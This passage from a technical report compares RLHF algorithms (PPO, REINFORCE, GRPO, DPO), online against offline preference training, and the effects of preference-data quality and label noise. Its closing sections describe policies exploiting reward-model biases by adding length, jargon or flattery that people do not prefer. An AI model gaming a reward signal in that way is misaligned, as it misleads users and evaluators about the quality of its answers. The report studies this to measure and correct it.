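| Method | TL;DR, 2B evaluator | HH, 2B evaluator | TL;DR, 7B evaluator | HH, 7B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
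| Actor-critic | 53% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |

REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO by 7 to 12 points in every column. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference between two win rates has a margin of about 10, so no single column is conclusive. The evaluators also judged the same trained models, so the table contains at most two independent comparisons, one for each dataset. Still, both favour REINFORCE, which matches the order in *Back to Basics*, although the gap is much smaller than the 23 points reported there for HH with Llama.

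Actor-critic, which uses a value model but no clipping, did about as badly as PPO, so clipping probably wasn't why PPO did badly. The way PPO used its value model is a more likely cause. This explanation would fit the earlier results on λ, but Spangher and colleagues didn't test it directly.

They estimated that their 7-billion-parameter judge was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that truly won every comparison would get a measured win rate of only about 70%, and one that truly won 70% would get 58%, so the real differences between methods would be larger than the measured ones. But GRPO scored 75% on TL;DR, which would then be possible only if it won every comparison and the judge happened to make fewer mistakes than expected. More likely, some comparisons were easier than those used to check the judge, or the judge shared some of the reward model's biases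 and favoured models that exploited them. If it shared those biases, the measured differences could instead be exaggerated.

The equal budgets weren't equally useful to every method, either. For PPO's third setting, Spangher and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples its words, but they did not vary λ, the clipping range or the number of passes over each batch. PPO has more settings than REINFORCE, so 27 combinations cover less of what might matter. For GRPO they varied the number of answers per prompt (10, 20 or 50), which directly affects the quality of its baseline. They acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might have produced better results than their broad survey.

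For a developer with limited time, though, that is a point in favour of the simpler methods. The experiment measured roughly how well each method does after modest tuning, and REINFORCE and GRPO did better on short tasks with a 2-billion-parameter model. A large company with months to tune PPO might see a smaller difference, or none.

### Old answers and small numerical errors

In all these comparisons, the models trained on fairly short answers, mostly written by a version of the policy close to the one being updated. Long runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often meet neither condition.

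Differences in answer length create a scheduling problem. *从 PPO 到 SAPO* ("From PPO to SAPO"), a 2026 Chinese-language explainer, describes batches where some answers end after 50 tokens and others run to 8,000. If training has to wait for the longest answer, most of the GPUs sit idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some machines generate answers continuously while others train on whatever is ready. AReaL, a 2025 system from Ant Research, reportedly reached 2.7 times the throughput of synchronous training this way. The drawback is that some of the answers come from an older version of the policy, and the gap between that version and the current one can grow if answers pile up in the queue.

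Plain REINFORCE handles old answers badly because its formula is correct only for answers generated by the current policy. If a token's probability has since fallen from 0.40 to 0.10, REINFORCE gives that token four times too much weight, which PPO's ratio corrects. If the token's advantage is negative, PPO's clipping also stops lowering its probability, since it has already fallen a lot. AReaL uses a version of PPO that also accounts for how old each answer is.

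Ratios can also drift when the answers are fresh. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. Suppose they differ by 0.1% per token over an 8,000-token answer. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the probability of the whole answer would typically be off by about 9%. If every error went in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of nearly 3,000. Dropout caused a milder mismatch of this kind in the PPO replication, where the researchers could simply turn it off.

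Schulman appears to share this view of why PPO's ratios and clipping matter again. According to *John Schulman on PPO's second wave in the LLM era*, a one-line online summary of his remarks, they became useful for language models because of numerical error, asynchronous training, noise in the model's own computations, and effects on entropy (the variety in the policy's output). The summary adds that the original PPO paper did not anticipate these uses. It is second-hand and gives no measurements, but asynchronous training and numerical mismatch are well-understood problems regardless of what Schulman said.

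This evidence undermines the idea that developers can safely do without any correction for old data. It is consistent with the finding in *Back to Basics* that clipping rarely took effect, since those runs used fresh batches. It doesn't favour PPO over GRPO, which uses the same ratios and clipping.

PPO's form of clipping isn't necessarily the right one. It limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which exaggerates changes in rare tokens. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, if a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2 and PPO stops raising it, although the policy has hardly changed. If another token goes from 0.50 to 0.59, the ratio is only 1.18 and PPO can keep raising it. The 2025 method DAPO raised the upper limit to help rare tokens. In *PPO is always my favorite RL algorithm, from game to LLM era*, one of the researchers behind DPPO, a 2026 alternative,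 credits DAPO with finding a critical problem with ratio clipping but argues that a higher limit doesn't address its root cause.

### Bringing back the value model

Methods that compare answers within a group also have a weakness on long reasoning problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and tries it eight times, there is a 66% chance that every attempt fails. RLOO and GRPO then provide no training signal from eight long answers. When one attempt does succeed, each token in a long detour gets as much credit as a token in the decisive step. ByteDance kept a value model in VAPO partly for this reason.

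Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, also wanted to keep the value model but tried to reduce the computing resources it needs. They argue that developers dropped it mostly for the practical reasons DeepSeek had given: it requires substantial computing resources and is difficult to train. They expect a good value model to be particularly useful for preventing collapse when training reuses old data.

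Their method, AsyPPO, uses value models much smaller than the policy. A single value model with 0.6 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion, but not as well as a full-sized value model. Averaging two small models barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained network, trained on the same data and made nearly identical predictions. Liu and colleagues then split the answers to each question between the two models, so that each saw every question but learned from different attempts. The models then made different mistakes, which made their average more reliable.

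The researchers also used the disagreement between the two models. They reasoned that where the predictions are almost the same, there is probably little left to learn. In one experiment that reused each batch heavily, they ignored the advantages for the 20% of positions where the models agreed most closely, and accuracy improved by about 6 points.

With 5,000 training questions, AsyPPO beat classic PPO by an average of more than 6% across maths benchmarks on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and by about 3% on 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. It also outperformed GRPO. AsyPPO used about 20% less peak memory than classic PPO and shortened each training step by around 20 seconds, out of roughly 800. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, it used two value models with 1.7 billion parameters each. At 16 bytes per parameter, training both takes about 54 gigabytes, compared with 224 for a value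 model the size of the policy.

These are the developers' own results on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so they don't show whether small value models would help in training on human preferences. OpenAI had trained the largest InstructGPT with a value model much smaller than the model itself, but never reported a comparison with a larger value model or with none.

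## Does it matter whether the model trains on its own fresh answers?

In PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO, the policy writes new answers throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Meta chose over PPO for Llama 3, can instead train on a fixed set of answer pairs that people judged months earlier, possibly written by another model. In theory both methods lead to the same policy. In most experiments a policy turns out better when it trains on its own recent answers, which it can do with either DPO's loss or PPO's.

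### From the ideal policy to DPO

DPO's derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, rearranged as before to give the reward:

reward = β log(ideal / reference) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs:

r(A) − r(B) = β log[ ideal(A) / reference(A) ] − β log[ ideal(B) / reference(B) ]

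The three-answer example from the start of this report, with β = 1, confirms this. Answer B had a reward of 1 and answer A had a reward of 0. The ideal policy was 1.74 times as likely as the reference model to give B, and 0.64 times as likely to give A. The natural logarithm of 1.74 / 0.64 is 1, the difference between the two rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training, π, in place of the ideal policy, and substituted the result into the usual loss for training a reward model:

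loss = −log σ( β log[ π(preferred) / reference(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / reference(rejected) ] )

The policy now also serves as a reward model. Its score for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. At the start every score is zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

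DPO keeps a policy and a frozen reference model in memory. At 7 billion parameters each, the two take about 126 gigabytes by the earlier estimates, half of what PPO needs. DPO also generates no text during training.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and the two-stage route (train a reward model, then optimise the policy against it) produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The policy and the reward model must be able to represent the same reward functions, the network must be able to represent the best policy, and each stage of training must reach its exact optimum. The proof holds for any number of preference pairs, but it assumes for simplicity that each loss has a single best solution.

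### Where the equivalence fails

Real preference data usually allow many solutions because, as Zeng and colleagues note, preferences do not in general determine a unique reward function. Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless, but an answer that appears in no comparison could have any reward.

Xu and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of three possible answers and a single comparison, in which a judge preferred answer 1 to answer 2:

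| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One optimum for DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives answers 1 and 2 the probabilities a and b, DPO's loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is lowest whenever b is zero and a is not, so a policy that gives answer 3 nine times out of ten can still minimise it. PPO cannot produce such a policy, because the reference model never gives answer 3 and the KL penalty for giving it is therefore infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise DPO's loss.

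The second half of the theorem depends on that zero. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so a reward model can fit the one comparison perfectly and still score answer 3 highly enough to lead PPO to the same bad policy. If answer 3 had a reference probability of 0.001 and β were 0.05, overrating it by 0.42 points would make PPO's ideal policy choose it nine times as often as answer 1.

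In practice, the methods differ mainly in which of the many solutions they reach. A reward model scores answer 3 by generalising from the comparisons it was trained on, and if the policy starts to produce answer 3, PPO measures the KL penalty on it directly. DPO never evaluates answer 3, and that answer's probability is whatever remains after the probabilities of the other two.

Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of such answers, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's explicit penalty kept their probabilities low.

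Researchers call this a problem of coverage, meaning how well the training pairs represent the answers a policy might give. Poor coverage matters more because DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Suppose both answers in a pair start at a probability of 0.10, then the preferred one falls to 0.05 and the other to 0.01. The loss falls because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the other, but a probability of 0.14 has moved to answers that nobody judged.

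*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred answers from the dataset became less likely in every run it tracked, most sharply in the offline runs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found the same drop with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but preferred answers became more likely with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on different data. The paired answers in the larger model's dataset often came from models of quite different ability, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

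### PPO against DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues also compared PPO with DPO on real tasks. They included iterated DPO, in which the policy writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the cycle repeats. The dialogue and safety results below are for Llama-2-7B, and the code results for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama:

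| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
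| CodeContest, ten submissions per problem | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On the dialogues, GPT-4 picked PPO's answer over DPO's 42% of the time, picked DPO's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When PPO was compared with iterated DPO, its lead shrank to 36% versus 28%. Training DPO on new answers also closed more than 60% of its gap with PPO in reward-model score. Much of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on this task therefore didn't require PPO.

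DPO can do badly when its training pairs look unlike the model's own writing. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled for both helpfulness and safety, DPO produced safe answers only 55% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset. First fine-tuning the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF raised this to 72%, and also removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it to 96%. Iterated DPO, which used the model's own answers, reached 99.7% in two rounds. PPO did about as well without any of this preparation, and its answers were much more helpful.

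The code results favour PPO most strongly, but they are hard to take at face value. After one pass over the CodeContest data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems, although the SFT model it started from had solved 15%. That looks like a failed training run, much like PPO's twelve-word answers in *Back to Basics*. PPO's lead also depends on improvements Xu and colleagues made to it, since their basic version scored 18% on the introductory APPS problems, against 34% for iterated DPO. With the smallest Code Llama, neither method beat supervised fine-tuning.

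These comparisons and the one in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* all change the loss, the use of a reward model and the source of the answers at the same time. To find out what fresh answers contribute, researchers have to keep the loss the same.

### The same loss with old and new answers

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared offline and online training using IPO, a relative of DPO. IPO trains the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, whereas DPO always rewards a wider gap. They relabelled four public datasets using an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of human judges. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new answers from the policy during training.

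Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL distance from the SFT model. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. However, they didn't give both methods the same amount of computation, and online training needs more.

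They then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save an online run's answers, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The old answers aren't good enough | Train offline on answers from a finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| A separate preference model judges more accurately than the policy | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with its win rate | The preference model was more accurate, but better-judging policies didn't write better answers |
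| Pushing two answers apart is a bad way to learn | Imitate the better answer of each pair instead | The gap mostly remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling experiment is the most informative. Offline training on the saved answers in their original order would repeat the online run step by step. Shuffling keeps every answer and label, but the answers no longer match the policy's current behaviour, and that alone removed most of the benefit. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers have to be recent but needn't come from the latest version of the policy.

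Offline training on excellent answers failed for a similar reason. When both answers in a pair come from a finished online policy, the model learns to choose between answers it would hardly ever write. Among the offline datasets Tang and colleagues built, the useful ones had at least one answer per pair from the SFT model that training starts from.

Coverage may still explain more than these results suggest. With larger policies, training on the shuffled answers came much closer to online performance on two of the three datasets. It also matched online performance when the policy was trained to imitate the better answer. The models were old T5 networks, smaller than current assistants, so the importance of exact order may not carry over to today's models.

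### When new answers help

Tajwar and colleagues tested when fresh answers matter, using artificial rewards based on length. In one experiment the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely wrote. In another it favoured answers of average length, about 200 tokens. They trained with PPO and varied how many answers it collected before updating, from 64 to 256, while keeping each gradient step at 64. With larger collections, more of the updates used stale answers.

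Fresher data gave faster learning and better results when the reward favoured very short answers. It made almost no difference when the reward favoured answers of average length, because the reference model's ordinary output already contained good examples. Fresher data might likewise make little difference when rewarding politeness in a model that is already polite, but help when rewarding an unusual way of solving problems.

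The three-answer example from the start of the report shows why. The reference model gave the best answer, C, only 1% of the time, so if it writes two answers to a prompt, there is a 2% chance that at least one is C. Once the policy gives C 64% of the time, as the ideal policy did at β = 0.25, the chance is 87%. Judges can then compare C with the other answers far more often for the same number of labels.

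Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove this for a simplified class of policies. Each round of online DPO moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch of comparisons more informative. To reach an error of ε, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), while any method restricted to pairs from the starting model needs, in the worst case, a number proportional to 1/ε². Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes a fixed number of extra comparisons online, but 100 times as many comparisons offline.

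Their result also allows for careful offline design. In theory, two rounds are enough if developers choose the pairs to be as informative as possible instead of sampling them from the policy.

The theorem assumes that every new pair gets a label from the true preferences, as if people judged each batch. In PPO, and in Tang and colleagues' online runs, the labels come from a model that learned from the old pairs. Those labels contain no new information about what people want, so the theorem can't explain why they help.

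### Why a detour through a reward model can pay off

Swamy and colleagues set out to solve this puzzle. A reward model can at best preserve the information in its training pairs, and probably loses some. The answers the policy writes add no information about human preferences. Training directly on the original pairs should therefore work at least as well.

In their experiments, training on the model's own fresh answers helped. They trained Pythia models on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using the same DPO loss and settings for offline and online training. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same 93,000 pairs ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether they used the full dataset or only a fraction of it.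 A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues generated the 25 summaries at the start of each online round, whereas PPO generates fresh answers throughout training. A single batch of the policy's own answers, ranked by a reward model, was still enough to produce the gap.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Song and colleagues had proved in 2024 that DPO needs better data coverage than online methods to keep the policy close to the reference model. That probably contributes, but Swamy and colleagues found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra examples make optimisation easier. Online training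 still improved the offline model when all the preference pairs came from the SFT model, so the reward model's advantage didn't depend on a wider range of training data.

They favour the explanation that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route from any position requires knowing which way to turn at every square. Likewise, a reward model for summaries scores only the finished text, while DPO's policy has to express the same preference through the probability of every token.

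In principle, a reward model can be converted into a policy and a policy into a reward model, but neural networks seem to need fewer examples to learn the reward model because it is the simpler function. A reward model can therefore get closer to people's real preferences than a DPO policy trained on the same pairs. Online training then does the hard computation of turning the reward model into a policy. It restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies.

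Some of their measurements fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO policies of the same size, and were also better at picking the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with a human-written one. To judge by this measure, a model has to know the human-written summary, in which case it could write that summary itself. Online training brought no improvement here, although the model hadn't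 reached its limit, since a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

Both results matched the predictions, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for one method to write better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model couldn't see the human summary it was meant to compare against, so it may simply have been inaccurate, in which case online training against it wouldn't be expected to help. The theory also implies that the gap should vanish with enough preference data. The gap stayed about the same at every dataset size tested, which the paper attributes to summarisation needing far more pairs than were available. The paper's explanation is the best supported of those it tested, though the evidence so far comes mainly from one task.

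### Is the advantage PPO's?

If fresh answers and a separate judge explain the benefit, DPO should gain as much from them as a policy-gradient method does. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Meta with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. The researchers kept DPO's loss and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers to match the policy: never, after a set number of training steps, or after every step. They also ran GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

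| Method | Math500, correct | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new answers every step | 58.7% | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to fully online DPO added 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard, which both test how well a model follows open-ended instructions. The difference between online DPO and GRPO was smaller, and which one scored higher depended on the test. On mathematics, updating the answers only once every 100 steps worked as well as updating them at every step. Developers can therefore generate answers in large parallel batches and keep most of the benefit.

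Even the offline run used the model's own answers, written before training began. Preference pairs from a different model can be worse still. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used DPO to train the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on answers from the smaller aya-3B. The gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative, whereas training on EuroLLM's own answers had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the answers matters, not their quality. That is plausible, since aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers. But answers good enough to improve a small model may be too weak for one three times its size.

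Offline training remains attractive when each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) makes this case for research agents, which carry out long, multi-step investigations. It had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and trained the model with DPO on about 21,000 such pairs. The attempts came from the model being trained, which avoids the mismatch in *CroCo*, and they had to be generated only once. Offline DPO also produced nearly half of the total AlpacaEval gain in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, which may be enough for a team that can't afford to train on fresh answers.

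Online preference training, however, can only learn from what the model produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If a model never writes a correct program, comparing its failures won't reveal one. Xu and colleagues ran into this on APPS, where iterated DPO had only five attempts at each problem. When all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, which brought back the kind of unfamiliar text that DPO handles badly. This may partly explain why iterated DPO did so poorly on code, while online DPO kept up with GRPO on mathematics.

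Most of PPO's advantage over DPO therefore seems to come from online training with a separate judge, which other online methods can also use. In Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments, online DPO beat PPO when the best answers were far from the reference model's usual output. PPO's own advantage in their results was that it could take eight gradient steps on each answer about as safely as one, which they credit to its correction for old data. An online method that imitates the best answers did worse with heavy reuse. Reusing answers saves generation time, but this is a much narrower benefit than the gap between PPO and offline DPO suggests.

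## How much depends on the preference data?

Two teams using the same base model and algorithm can still produce different assistants, because the preference data determine what the algorithm optimises. If the prompts contain no code, the data hold little evidence about which programs people prefer. If both answers to a prompt are poor, a comparison shows only which poor answer is better. Labellers can also choose the wrong answer, by accident or because they share a habit such as favouring long answers. The reward model generalises from these choices to answers nobody has judged, and can exaggerate slight tendencies in the labels.

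To measure the effect of preference data, researchers keep the algorithm fixed and change the data. Many of them use DPO because it takes little compute, but not all DPO results carry over to PPO.

### The quality of the compared answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how much the quality of each answer in a pair matters. They gathered several answers to each prompt, used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort them into five tiers from best to worst, and trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on different combinations. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset:

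| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Raising the quality of the preferred answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the quality of the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. Both changes also widen the quality gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues ran another test to separate the effects. Better preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, and a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were identical.

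Their theory explains why the preferred answers matter so much. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, the policy that minimises DPO's loss is proportional to

reference probability × (frequency among preferred answers / frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the reference probabilities cancel and the policy reproduces the preferred answers.

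DPO under these conditions is close to imitation, and the experiments support this. Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers alone scored 35.8, almost as much as DPO on the best and worst answers together. Most of the gain therefore came from copying good text, and the comparisons added little. PPO never copies the answers in its preference data, so their quality probably affects it less directly. The effect of the data also depends on the test. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every combination in the table scored between 78.6% and 80.8%, compared with 76.8% before DPO.

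Training on the model's own answers still helped, which is consistent with the work on online training. With rejected answers from the model in 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

A preference pair also doesn't record how good each answer is. DPO treats a pair scored 9 and 8 like a pair scored 9 and 1, so it can make a very good answer less likely just because a slightly better one existed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, added the scores to the prompts. Each pair then appears twice with different target scores. For the pair scored 9 and 8, the first answer is preferred when the prompt requests a 9, and the second when it requests an 8. After training, the prompt requests the highest score. This improved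 DPO on several open models without any new answers. PPO's reward model already gives every answer a score, so PPO needs this fix less.

### Do bad datasets exaggerate the effect?

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public preference datasets by training eight models on each with DPO and the same settings. They also built their own mixture, UltraMix, from the five. These are average scores on 14 benchmarks for two of the models:

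| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

A sceptic could object that such comparisons overstate the importance of data by including datasets that no sensible developer would choose. HelpSteer contains many pairs of nearly identical answers, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks, so a low average on general benchmarks is unsurprising.

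Averaged over the eight models, the gap between the best and worst of the five datasets is 3.0 points. Without HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs it is 2.1, so these two weak datasets account for about a third of the gap. UltraMix beat TuluDPO, the best of the five, on every model, by 1.6 points on average. TuluDPO's average gain over the SFT models was 3.1 points, so switching to UltraMix increased the benefit of preference training by about half. The objection that weak datasets inflate the effect of data is therefore partly right, but a substantial effect remains. The objection applies equally to the 14 datasets ranked in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and to comparisons of algorithms, where one badly tuned PPO run can inflate the difference.

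Djuhera and colleagues used a separate reward model to check the labels. In four of the five datasets, it gave the answer labelled as preferred the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. They call the remaining pairs misaligned, but the reward model can be wrong. InstructGPT's labellers also disagreed with one another about as often.

UltraMix seems to have gained more from covering a wider range of tasks than from removing those pairs. The first version kept only pairs with clear prompts and labels that the reward model agreed with, and it beat TuluDPO by just 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. Adding about 20,000 pairs, mostly maths and code with some general questions, raised the scores by another 1.9 and 1.6 points. But the team chose these additions after seeing where the first version did badly on the same benchmarks, which probably inflated the final scores.

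Changing the preference dataset has little effect on some model behaviours. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) measured which personality traits and jobs a model associates with African American English and with Standard American English. They tried DPO, RLOO and another method on Llama 3 8B, and then DPO with other preference datasets and another base model. None of these changes meaningfully altered the associations the models had acquired in pretraining. The preference datasets contained few, if any, comparisons targeting these associations, which may be why training had little effect on them.

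### Random mistakes in the labels

If people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time and random errors reverse 30% of the labels, A still wins 62% of the recorded comparisons. The difference in reward that a Bradley-Terry model learns shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49 but keeps the right sign. As long as random errors reverse fewer than half of the labels, enough data will recover the right order, but measuring A's smaller lead equally well takes about six times as many comparisons.

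Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found this tolerance in practice in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. In 13 of the 16 cases, the reward model kept more than 90% of its original accuracy. Its predictions moved closer to 50%, but it usually still ranked the better answer first. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline with graded ratings. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half random and 53%, close to chance, with all random.

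High reward model accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy, though. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the reward model still had high test accuracy when its labels were noisy, but the policy trained on that model did much worse. The reward model was accurate on behaviour like its training examples but failed on the unfamiliar behaviour that reinforcement learning produced. The experiments used control tasks rather than language, but language models can drift from the reward model's training data in the same way.

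Real mistakes are also less evenly spread than artificial ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues are noisy, and argues that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. On those prompts, wrong labels could outnumber right ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse and that reversing their labels improved it, which would be unlikely if most of those labels had been right.

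Some disagreement in preference data comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long, in which case no single label is correct.

### Why shared biases do more harm

More labels average out accidents, but they only make a shared bias easier for the reward model to learn. Gao and colleagues' study of reward-model over-optimisation explains why this difference matters so much. Gao and colleagues first consider a reward model whose score is the true quality of an answer plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average,

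variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

extra points of quality. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. Optimisation is inefficient in that case, but it never makes the answers worse.

In the experiments, however, the true score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to rules that hold in the training data but fail beyond it. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy keeps adding words after they stop helping. If a reward model adds 0.3 points for every extra 100 words, then at β = 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of an answer 100 words longer by exp(3), about 20, even if the extra words add nothing.

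A consistent error is harmless if it affects every answer equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that shifting all the ratings made little difference. Errors are harmful when they correlate with a feature that the policy can change, such as length or tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters whose judgement shifts in the same direction because they work under the same conditions. It cites evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent a model from amplifying such a bias.

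*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this amplification. In a sample of the training data behind several popular reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, labellers chose that answer 54% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared the reward models' choices with the majority view of three people. On average, the exaggerated feature had a weak negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a stronger positive correlation with a reward model's (+0.36).

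Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, because people liked lists too. Each feature had only 100 pairs with human judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected part of the problem by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39% to 33%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench did not drop.

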